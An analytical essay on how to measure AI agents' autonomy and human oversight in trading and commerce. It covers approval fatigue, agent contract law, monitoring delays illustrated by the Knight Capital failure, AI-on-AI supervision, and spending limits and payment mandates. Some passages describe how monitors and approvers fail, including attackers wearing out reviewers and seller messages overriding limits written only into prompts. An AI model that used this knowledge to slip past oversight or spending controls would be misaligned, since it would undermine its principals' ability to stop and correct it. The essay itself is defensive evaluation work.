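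Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 80% appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share of calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude assigned all these labels. When researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. The 73% figure is therefore probably too high, at least as a measure of the involvement visible in the records.

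One group of calls, which concerned cryptocurrency trading for profit, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest in the sample, and 2.2 out of 10 for risk. Agents that did small, well-defined jobs such as booking restaurants scored 3 to 4 for autonomy. Trading can lose money very quickly, but the sums may have been small or the trades simulated, which could explain the low risk score. The 7.7 means little more than that the trading agents appeared to act without much explicit instruction at the moment of the call. Single calls don't show how long an agent traded without help.

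Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most, and every call came from one provider's models. Programmers can usually test an agent's work before releasing it and undo it afterwards, but someone whose agent has paid for stolen goods can't do either. The way people supervise Claude Code may therefore not carry over to trading.

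### Deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the autonomy that models could handle but don't use, and gives three pieces of evidence for it. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something other than capability had been limiting them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

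The last comparison is the weakest, because METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same task in a fraction of that. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The staff figures are compatible with an overhang, but also with a simpler explanation: the models improved, and people stepped in less because there was less to fix. The smooth growth is better evidence of an overhang, since it suggests that users or the product determine its pace.

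The word "handle" is also a problem for market agents, because an agent can succeed at nearly every purchase and still lose money. Suppose the bicycle agent makes its usual $12 on each of 99 purchases, then loses $1,300 to fraud on the hundredth. Its success rate is 99%, but it has lost $112 overall. An approver who stopped only the worst purchase would be worth keeping. This kind of caution may partly explain why people let agents do less than they can, but the usage data can't separate caution from habit.

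Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides more recent data than the figures from early 2026. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April and reports an average of around 10 agent actions per human prompt. The average was about 8 when users kept most of the decisions about execution, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Prompts from experts, who are best able to judge the work, led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for novices.

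Data from a second provider, OpenAI, show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, found that typical users hand over substantial blocks of work but don't keep agents running around the clock, while a small group of heavy users is rapidly expanding its use. The study's measure of running time excludes long gaps, which often occur because an agent is waiting for its user. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, over 70% of users in May 2026 asked Codex to do something that would take a person more than an hour, though Codex may have needed much less time.

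The biggest change came in August 2026, when Anthropic stopped asking for approval by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated classifier checks each action. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person about each action. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it.

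The move supports Feng and colleagues' argument fairly directly, because a company changed how often people approve an agent's actions by changing a default, without needing a more capable model. Because the default changed, comparing the February auto-approval rates with later ones is not a sound way to measure growing trust.

### Why counting approvals misleads

People generally say they want to make the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, and many were happy for an AI to do much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Whether having the final decision protects people depends on how they use it, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

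Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the requests, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they evidently did exercise judgement when they had something substantial to review.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

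Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the test conditions probably made people look careless, because they worked in an artificial environment with no code or money of their own to lose. But those conditions don't easily explain the decline during the session, since the stakes were just as artificial at the start. A market agent that sends its owner 100 requests a week may produce the same decline.

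People outside the software industry did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, although it measured something less clear-cut. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or refused each action individually. They approved 40% of the unrequested actions and took about eight seconds per decision on average. For example, 35% approved buying $12 travel insurance, and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

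Approving an unrequested purchase isn't always a mistake, since some people may have wanted travel insurance. The most popular of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% approved and which was unlikely to harm anyone. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%, which is still high for actions like reading private messages and posting publicly that the user is away.

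A second group of 35 first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, more than the people who had to decide on everything. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this, and assigned some of the later recruits to this group without randomisation. Whatever the reason, an instruction to ask before spending money gave weaker protection than it appears to.

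For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a person may be rejecting one action or the whole approach behind it. If the owner turns down a $90 racing bike, the agent can't tell whether to look for a cheaper one or stop buying racing bikes.

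*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued for sending people only uncertain or high-impact actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers out on purpose, or to show them harmless-looking summaries. In a market, the other side of a negotiation would have a reason to try either tactic.

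A person who approves nothing may still intervene well. Suppose the bicycle agent buys 500 bicycles in five weeks, including ten stolen ones from the same seller. An owner who approves every purchase with the attention of Anthropic's testers will stop one or two of the ten. Another owner approves nothing, but traces the stolen bicycles to the seller after the third one and tells the agent to avoid that seller, which prevents the other seven purchases. A count of approvals would give 500 for the first owner and zero for the second, and would wrongly rank the first as having more control over the agent.

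The example depends on the thefts having something in common. If the ten bicycles had come from ten different sellers, the second owner would have prevented none of the thefts, and the first would still have prevented one or two. Intervention works well for mistakes that repeat or that people can reverse, while approval works better for a single large payment.

Intervention also requires a person who still understands the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. An owner who hasn't priced a bicycle for a year may no longer notice when the agent overpays. This makes Anthropic's findings about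 experienced users less reassuring, because the programmers who interrupt agents well today learned to program before they had agents, and their successors may learn with agents from the start.

A useful record of human involvement would include the number of approvals, how long people spent on each one, how often they caught bad requests that an evaluator had planted, and what changed after they intervened.

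### Deals that nobody reviewed

A deal can bind an agent's principal even if the principal never approved it or knew about it. In the United States, the main source of this rule is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that states can adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer.

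In the West Virginia Legislature's version of Section 14, *Automated transaction*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even when no person knew about or checked what the agents did or which terms they agreed. Legislators wrote this for much simpler programs, long before language models could negotiate, but the wording does not depend on how the software works.

A second rule covers deals between an electronic agent and a person, which is the bicycle agent's usual situation. A contract can form when a private seller takes an action, such as pressing "accept", that the seller is free not to take and has reason to know will complete the sale. The contract may bind both the seller and the agent's owner, even though only the seller has reviewed the deal.

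The Act treats a person's errors differently from an agent's. Under section 10, a seller who types $30 instead of $300 can get out of the deal if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, provided the seller reports it promptly and hasn't benefited from it. The section doesn't give the agent's owner the same right when the agent makes the error. The owner would have to rely on ordinary contract law, such as its rules on mistakes that the other side knew about.

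The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar template for national laws in 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under it, a court can't refuse to recognise a contract merely because no person reviewed or intervened in what the automated system did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected.

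If the bicycle agent offers $4,000 for a child's bicycle listed at $40, the seller should realise that something has gone wrong, and under that provision probably couldn't hold the owner to the price. If the agent pays $55 for the same bicycle, the seller has no reason to suspect anything, and the owner is $15 worse off.

A principal's legal responsibility for a deal is not evidence that a person took part in it. An agent can make a thousand deals without anyone approving them or intervening, and its principal will still owe the money for all of them, because the law treats the deals as the principal's. This liability gives the principal a strong reason to find out what the agent has been buying.

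## Monitoring and the power to stop an agent

An owner who is liable for deals that nobody reviewed can at least read the agent's log, but how much that helps depends on when they read it. If the owner learns from the log on Monday that the agent sold twenty bicycles too cheaply over the weekend, they can correct the pricing for later sales, but those bicycles have already been sold.

Monitoring controls an agent only when four steps happen in time: software records what the agent does, a person or program detects a problem, a person or a rule written in advance decides how to respond, and someone or something stops the agent. A log that nobody can act on in time completes only the first step. It can support a refund claim or help improve the agent's instructions, but it gives no control over the sale the agent is making now. An owner who has only an off-switch must still notice the problem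 before using it.

### What delay costs

A simple estimate of the damage from a continuing error is

loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

Suppose a pricing error makes the bicycle agent sell every bicycle for $30 less than it could have got. The low prices attract buyers, so it sells four an hour and loses $120 an hour. If the owner finds the error after 12 hours, the agent has sold 48 bicycles and lost about $1,440, more than the business's usual weekly margin of $1,200. If an alert leads someone to stop the agent within 15 minutes, it sells one bicycle at the wrong price and loses about $30.

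The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant and that nothing else limits the loss. With only 20 bicycles in stock, the agent could lose at most $600 this way, however long the owner slept.

Checking more often lets the owner find errors sooner but takes more of the owner's time. An error can begin at any point between two checks, so on average the owner finds it after half the interval. The table below assumes that each check takes one minute, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour, and that an error like this occurs once every ten weeks.

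| Time between checks | Checks per week | Cost of checking | Average loss per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 672 | $336.00 | $1.50 | $337.50 |
| 4 hours | 42 | $21.00 | $24.00 | $45.00 |
| 12 hours | 14 | $7.00 | $72.00 | $79.00 |
| 24 hours | 7 | $3.50 | $144.00 | $147.50 |

Checking every four hours is cheapest, but few owners would get up twice a night to do it. A program can compare every sale with recent prices at almost no cost.

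That program could also suspend the agent and wait for the owner to wake up. Suspension costs about $7 an hour in lost margin, so a false alarm that stops trading for 12 hours costs about $86. Catching the real error within 15 minutes saves $1,410, or about $1,324 after subtracting the margin lost overnight. The owner could therefore accept about 15 false alarms for each real error and still save money.

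### What trading rules require

Financial trading has the most developed practice for monitoring and stopping automated agents, because firms there have long used software that can lose money faster than a person can follow. The rules for such trading show what regulators consider adequate supervision, although they don't apply to agents that trade goods such as used bicycles.

The current text of MiFID II, the European Union's financial markets directive, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention" (European Union, 2025). These parameters include whether and when to place the order, its price and its quantity. Software that only chooses which exchange receives an order doesn't count.

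Regulators apply the quoted phrase even to a system whose trader approves every order, although the wording seems to exclude it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that an algorithm has still set the order's parameters even if a trader authorises it. The phrase excludes only software that tells a trader about an opportunity and leaves the whole order to people. The British version of a supplementary rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, has a similar effect. It treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage from initiating an order to executing it.

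This is nearly the opposite of the definition by Mao and colleagues, which excludes systems that wait for approval. Regulators include these systems because they want controls on any software that can send a bad order, even one that a trader has approved.

The European Commission's technical standard RTS 6, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the detailed duties for all four steps.

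**Recording.** A firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. It must also compare its own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and others, in real time if they supply them in real time. This can reveal errors even in a complete log. The bicycle owner could likewise compare the agent's log with the bank statement. Under MiFID II, high-frequency traders must also keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, including cancellations.

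While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor for disorderly trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. Its separate system for detecting market manipulation must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. An investigator can still use a manipulation alert the next morning, but a runaway algorithm may have bankrupted the firm by then.

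The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader and can challenge them. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. Firms must test their emergency contacts periodically, including outside trading hours.

A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and have arrangements for managing the remaining positions. An execution throttle disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on.

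The throttle sensibly lets software stop trading without waiting for a person, but requires a person to resume it. It also limits how much the strategy can do before it needs a human again, and a claim of autonomy should include this kind of limit.

RTS 6 sets a time limit in seconds for the alert but not for the human response, which must come "as soon as possible". A firm could therefore comply with the alert rule and still take half an hour to work out what an alert meant.

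The main American rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), puts more weight on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. It dates from 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors or duplicates. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. Brokers must control these safeguards directly and exclusively, with limited exceptions.

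If a limit blocks an order, detecting the error, deciding what to do and stopping the order take almost no time. But limits catch only errors large enough to exceed them. If the bicycle agent could sell at up to 25% below the usual price, a mistaken $30 discount on a $150 bicycle would pass every time.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it had position limits, a monitoring screen and staff watching, but it still lost more than $460 million. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

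The failure began in a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating it for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

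In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could not detect that the parent orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

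At about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff. It sent 97 emails that named the order program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, although reading and understanding one could have allowed staff to prevent the entire loss.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The monitoring screen ran behind during busy periods, issued no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to remember them. The account had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the software sending the orders. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones were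 coming from.

Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too.

So people detected the problem fairly quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back.

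Those positions total $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for every second of the incident. At that average pace, a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the trading in about a second. An alert after five seconds, the longest delay RTS 6 allows, would have arrived with about $12 million of positions open. A person who then took ten minutes to decide would have let almost $1.5 billion more build up.

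The loss came to about $10 million per minute of trading, but it wasn't final when the program stopped. Knight still held the positions, and the final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. For agents that hold assets, the estimate above must therefore also include the gain or loss on any positions still open when they stop.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not examine more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders.

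The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's program failed, so the rule alone was not enough to prevent the failure. Compliance may still be uneven. CMS's *FCA*, a law firm's summary of a review by Britain's financial regulator, reports significant variation in how well trading firms comply with RTS 6, although most understood their obligations.

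Knight's automated program had no judgement of its own. Agents built on language models usually act far more slowly, which gives people more time to respond. However, the agents' mistakes may be harder to explain than a missing counter, and Knight's staff lost most of their time looking for an explanation. A rule to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault would help in both cases.

### What regulators have added for AI

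Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents, mostly by applying existing duties to them. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) and kept one on the market access rule. According to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation or go beyond what their users intended to authorise. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), lists the controls that FINRA wants firms to consider: monitoring which systems an agent can access, defining how people oversee it, logging its actions and decisions, and restricting what it can do. These controls are sensible, but a firm could address all of them without knowing how long it would take to stop an agent.

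ESMA's guidance acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, and recommends that firms cover AI in the annual self-assessments they already have to make. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and suggests that firms retest a model after retraining it. Firms must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

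ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader as an order approaches a limit. It recommends that dismissing a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again. This may reduce the rubber-stamping that makes approval weak protection, though ESMA gives no data on this.

It also expects firms to catch loops by comparing the total of an algorithm's child orders with the parent order. Knight had no such check on its order program, and one would have caught Power Peg almost immediately.

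### Five measures of monitoring

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "supervisory observability", meaning how visible its behaviour is to its supervisors. Gong doesn't provide a way to measure observability in a particular deployment, but trading practice and the failure at Knight suggest five measures.

| Measure | Definition | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
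|---|---|---|
| Share of actions observed | Actions that a person or program examined, divided by all actions | Unknown; the main screen showed positions, sometimes late |
| Time to detection | From the first wrong action until someone or something recognises a problem | Short; staff saw positions building at the open |
| Time to stop | From detection until the last wrong action, including the time to decide | Most of 45 minutes |
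| Positions left open | Assets, debts and live offers that remain after the stop | About $6.65 billion |
| Agents per supervisor | Agents running at once for each person able to stop them | Not reported |

**Share of actions observed** should count only actions that someone has examined, since an owner may not read the agent's logs. Reporting the share by value also helps. An owner who looks only at purchases above $200 might examine 5% of the agent's purchases but a third of its spending.

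**Time to detection** is hard to measure from normal operation because some errors are never found. An evaluator can plant harmless errors at random hours, without warning the supervisor, and time the responses. The slowest result matters more than the average because a supervisor might respond in five minutes during the day but take eight hours at night, and a typical response time would not reflect the delay at night.

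**Time to stop** should run until the agent no longer has any effect in the market. If the owner suspends the bicycle agent but its advertisements stay online, a buyer can still press "accept", which may form a contract. The agent hasn't fully stopped until someone withdraws the advertisements and the outstanding offers.

**Positions left open** when the owner stops an agent show how much work it leaves for people. If the agent has 30 unsold bicycles that cost $80 each, the business has $2,400 tied up in stock. Couriers may also be on their way to collect more, and a person has to deal with all of it. This is partly why RTS 6 requires plans for handling open positions as well as a kill switch.

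The number of **agents per supervisor** matters because waiting time grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent raises an alert every two hours on average, and a supervisor takes about five minutes to handle one. The supervisor is then busy 42% of the time with ten agents and 83% with twenty. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and varying handling times, the average wait is s × u / (1 − u), where s is the average handling time and u is the share of time the supervisor is busy. The average wait is therefore less than 4 minutes with ten agents and 25 minutes with twenty. At the bicycle agent's $120 an hour, the longer wait costs $50 per error before the supervisor looks at it.

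The queue formula assumes that the agents fail independently. If all twenty use the same model and a faulty update affects them all, twenty alerts arrive together and the last one waits 95 minutes. A supervisor who can stop the whole group with one command avoids that queue, so anyone reporting the ratio should always describe what one person can stop at once.

### When another AI does the monitoring

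Companies can get around the limit on how many agents one person can supervise by using software to supervise the agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that financial firms are exploring agents that monitor trading alerts and escalate possible problems, and agents that execute orders with varying human oversight. A firm that combined the two would have one AI system monitoring another's trades.

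If another AI supervises a trading agent and no person looks at the trades, the operation may be safer, but no human is monitoring it. An evaluator who gave the agent a lower autonomy score because of this supervision would be confusing safety with human involvement.

The usual reply is that people can supervise the monitoring software. They choose what it checks for, receive its alerts, and can replace it if it performs badly. RTS 6 already allows a similar arrangement, in which software produces the five-second alerts and staff respond to them. Software may also monitor better than people do. Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did.

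The reply works only if people can find out what the supervisor misses. If it catches 89% of bad trades, a person who reads only its alerts never sees the other 11%. That person also cannot tell whether a week without alerts means that the agent made no mistakes or that the supervisor had stopped working.

People monitoring an agent could review a random sample of the trades that raised no alert. If 1% of those trades are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance. For an agent that makes 100 bicycle sales a week, a sample of 300 means reading every unflagged sale for three weeks. If only one trade in a thousand is bad, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 sales, which takes more than half a year. Planting known errors is much quicker, but it tests only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

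The supervisor also has to be independent. RTS 6 requires human risk staff who don't answer to the trader, and an AI supervisor should meet at least that standard. The trading agent shouldn't be able to change the supervisor's settings, send it instructions or turn it off. Using a different model for the supervisor would also help, because two copies of the same model may miss the same mistake or be manipulated by the same malicious message.

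The objection is therefore right about classification, and the reply is right that human control can continue indirectly. An evaluation can reflect both points by stating who or what performs each of the four steps, and how long the system can run before a person must act. Suppose a program records the bicycle agent's sales, detects errors and suspends trading, while the owner tests the program once a month and is the only one who can restart the agent. The agent can then run for up to a month without human monitoring, but only until the program detects an error.

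## Who controls the money, accounts and computers

A person can stop an agent from trading without reviewing its trades. For example, if the owner of the bicycle agent forgets to pay the company that hosts it, the agent stops, even if it has been pricing bicycles well. For most market agents, the principal shares this kind of control with several companies, some of which may not know the agent exists.

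### What an agent needs to keep trading

The bicycle agent needs a model, a computer to run its harness, an identity that marketplaces accept, a payment account and operating funds.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The AI company, by suspending the account or retiring the model; the owner, by cancelling | The agent can't decide anything further |
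| Hosting | The cloud company or the owner | The harness stops, though advertisements stay online |
| Identity | The marketplace, by closing the account in the owner's name | The agent can't list bicycles or make offers there |
| Payment account | The bank, the card network or the owner | The agent can bargain but can't pay |
| Operating funds | The owner, or anyone able to freeze the account | The agent runs until its bills fall due |

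An agent's owner could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer at home. The agent would then need neither an AI company nor a cloud company, but it would depend just as much on people, because the owner could still unplug the computer.

Companies withdraw access for ordinary business reasons. Fortune reports that in March 2026 OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, an earlier ChatGPT shopping feature that made errors and charged a fee that deterred merchants. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). United Airlines restricts AI agents, including those that reach it through travel agencies.

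An evaluator can estimate how long an agent would last without each of these five things. For money, divide the agent's cash by the difference between its weekly costs and its weekly income. If the bicycle agent has $2,100, costs $700 a week to run and sells nothing, it lasts three weeks without more money from its owner. If the AI company suspends the agent's account, it lasts only a few seconds and can't finish its next message. Both figures are worth reporting because they differ so much for the same agent.

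The evaluator should also check whether the agent could find a replacement without a person's help. Identity may be the hardest thing to replace. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, cites tests in which models did much of the work of setting themselves up on outside computers but struggled with identity checks. Newer models may do better, although identity checks are meant to confirm that a real person is behind an account.

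### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

Some companies call an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet autonomous because, they claim, it can earn, spend and survive alone. The wallet is software that holds the secret keys needed to authorise payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Allen and colleagues list this claim among five common misconceptions and argue that it mixes up two meanings of autonomy.

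By "autonomy", AI researchers usually mean *intelligence autonomy*, the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules written in advance. Blockchain developers who call a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) autonomous mean *execution autonomy*, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract that pays out a fixed sum on a fixed date may have a lot of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy. Project Deal's agents had intelligence autonomy, since they chose their own trading partners and prices, but little execution autonomy, since Anthropic's staff could have shut down the market at any moment.

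According to Allen and colleagues, a wallet gives the bicycle agent automation, because its software can then make payments without waiting for a person. The agent doesn't need a blockchain for this, since software can also use conventional financial systems. The wallet adds neither kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the agent better at judging bicycles, and the people who run its server can still turn it off.

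Allen and colleagues accept the narrower claim that a blockchain can treat an agent's payment exactly like a person's and make it harder for anyone to block. But how hard it is to block depends on the kind of money. Most agent payments on blockchains use stablecoins, tokens whose issuers keep their value at one dollar. The two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when authorities enforcing sanctions ask them to.

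The argument holds for infrastructure control but is a little too strong for autonomy as a whole. If the owner approved every payment last week and the agent pays from its own wallet this week, human involvement has fallen, and a measure of approval should record that.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, takes the opposite view and argues that agents need their own assets and identity to be real participants in an economy. Xu writes that every agent ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, and that agents will remain tools until this changes. Xu adds that people couldn't supervise millions of agents by hand.

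Xu's solution is a blockchain, where an agent could create its own identity by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, with no passport or sponsor. Smart contracts would replace the courts, which agents can't use. One agent would deposit a payment, another would submit proof that it had done the work, and the contract would check the proof and release the money. This could work well for a computation, whose result a program can check, but less well for a used bicycle, because the contract would have to rely on a courier or a camera to detect a cracked frame.

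The disagreement is partly about what an economic actor is. A purchasing manager may spend millions of dollars of her employer's money and own none of it, yet few people would call her a tool. AI agents can already form contracts that bind their principals, even if they can't be parties to them. So an agent can make real decisions in a market without owning assets. But the manager can resign and live on her savings, while an agent that loses its principal's account has no money to keep running. Xu's requirements are therefore a better test of whether an agent could continue without its principal than of how freely it trades while it has one.

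They are also not enough to make an agent independent. Xu's proposed architecture starts with hardware and energy, which an agent would have to buy from someone, and Xu acknowledges that a machine's goals must come from outside it.

### Spending limits

Most companies are building more modest systems, in which the principal keeps the money and lets the agent spend it within limits. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a 2026 paper on payments between agents, explains that an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet suits this badly because whoever has the key controls everything in it. The paper recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of approved trading partners, human approval above a set threshold, and a way to revoke the agent's access in an emergency.

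It also recommends building the strictest limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) also argues that this boundary matters because a model's output varies from one run to the next, and the wallet turns that output into a definite authorisation. If the bicycle agent's $150 limit is only in its prompt, the model may not follow it, or a seller's message may override it. If the wallet enforces the limit, a payment of $200 fails whatever the model writes.

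A single limit is rarely enough. If the agent buys 100 bicycles a week, a cap of $150 per bicycle still allows it to spend $15,000. If bicycles normally cost $80 each, it needs about $8,000 a week, so adding a weekly cap of $9,000 would limit its overspending to about $1,000. Neither cap would stop it from spending the usual $8,000 on stolen bicycles.

An agent's independence also depends on who can reverse its payments. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), Visa and OpenAI announced a plan in June 2026 that would let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and decide when it must ask for approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments). Allen and colleagues point out that blockchain payments are final by design, so no operator can undo a fraudulent one. They suggest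 limits on how much and how often an agent can pay, plus automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend it when its spending speeds up abnormally. People can correct some of the mistakes of an agent that pays by card, which makes it safer but less independent.

### Signed mandates in AP2

A shop cannot tell from a spending cap what the user wanted to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this problem. According to AP2's website, Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

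AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two digitally signed documents. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate proves to payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a code computed from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes the price or the items afterwards, the code no longer matches.

When the user is present, they see the final checkout and sign both mandates themselves. When the user is absent, the procedure has more steps:

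1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain limits on what it may buy and pay.
2. The user reads and signs them on a trusted screen. The protocol doesn't allow a language model to run this screen, since the model could misrepresent what the user is signing.
3. The agent finds something to buy, obtains the merchant's signed checkout and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so another agent can't use them.
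4. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the user's limits, using ordinary code instead of a language model, and refuse it if any limit fails.

Suppose the owner of the bicycle business signs a mandate to buy one touring bicycle for up to $120, and the mandate expires at 8 p.m. A bicycle priced at $130 fails the check, but one priced at $115 passes even if it is worth only $60, because the mandate doesn't specify what a bicycle is worth.

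Signing an open mandate counts as setup, because the owner agrees to a range of purchases and doesn't see the one the agent makes. If the owner signs a closed mandate, that is an approval. An evaluator could therefore use AP2's records to calculate the share of purchases that a person approved, by counting the closed mandates signed with the owner's key.

AP2 suits an occasional shopper better than a busy trader. An agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, a rule meant to stop it from making several purchases with the same mandate. The bicycle agent would apparently need 100 open mandates a week, though its owner could perhaps sign them in batches. The protocol also doesn't cover one agent passing its mandate to another. It allows new types of limit, so later versions may suit traders better.

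### Machine payments through x402

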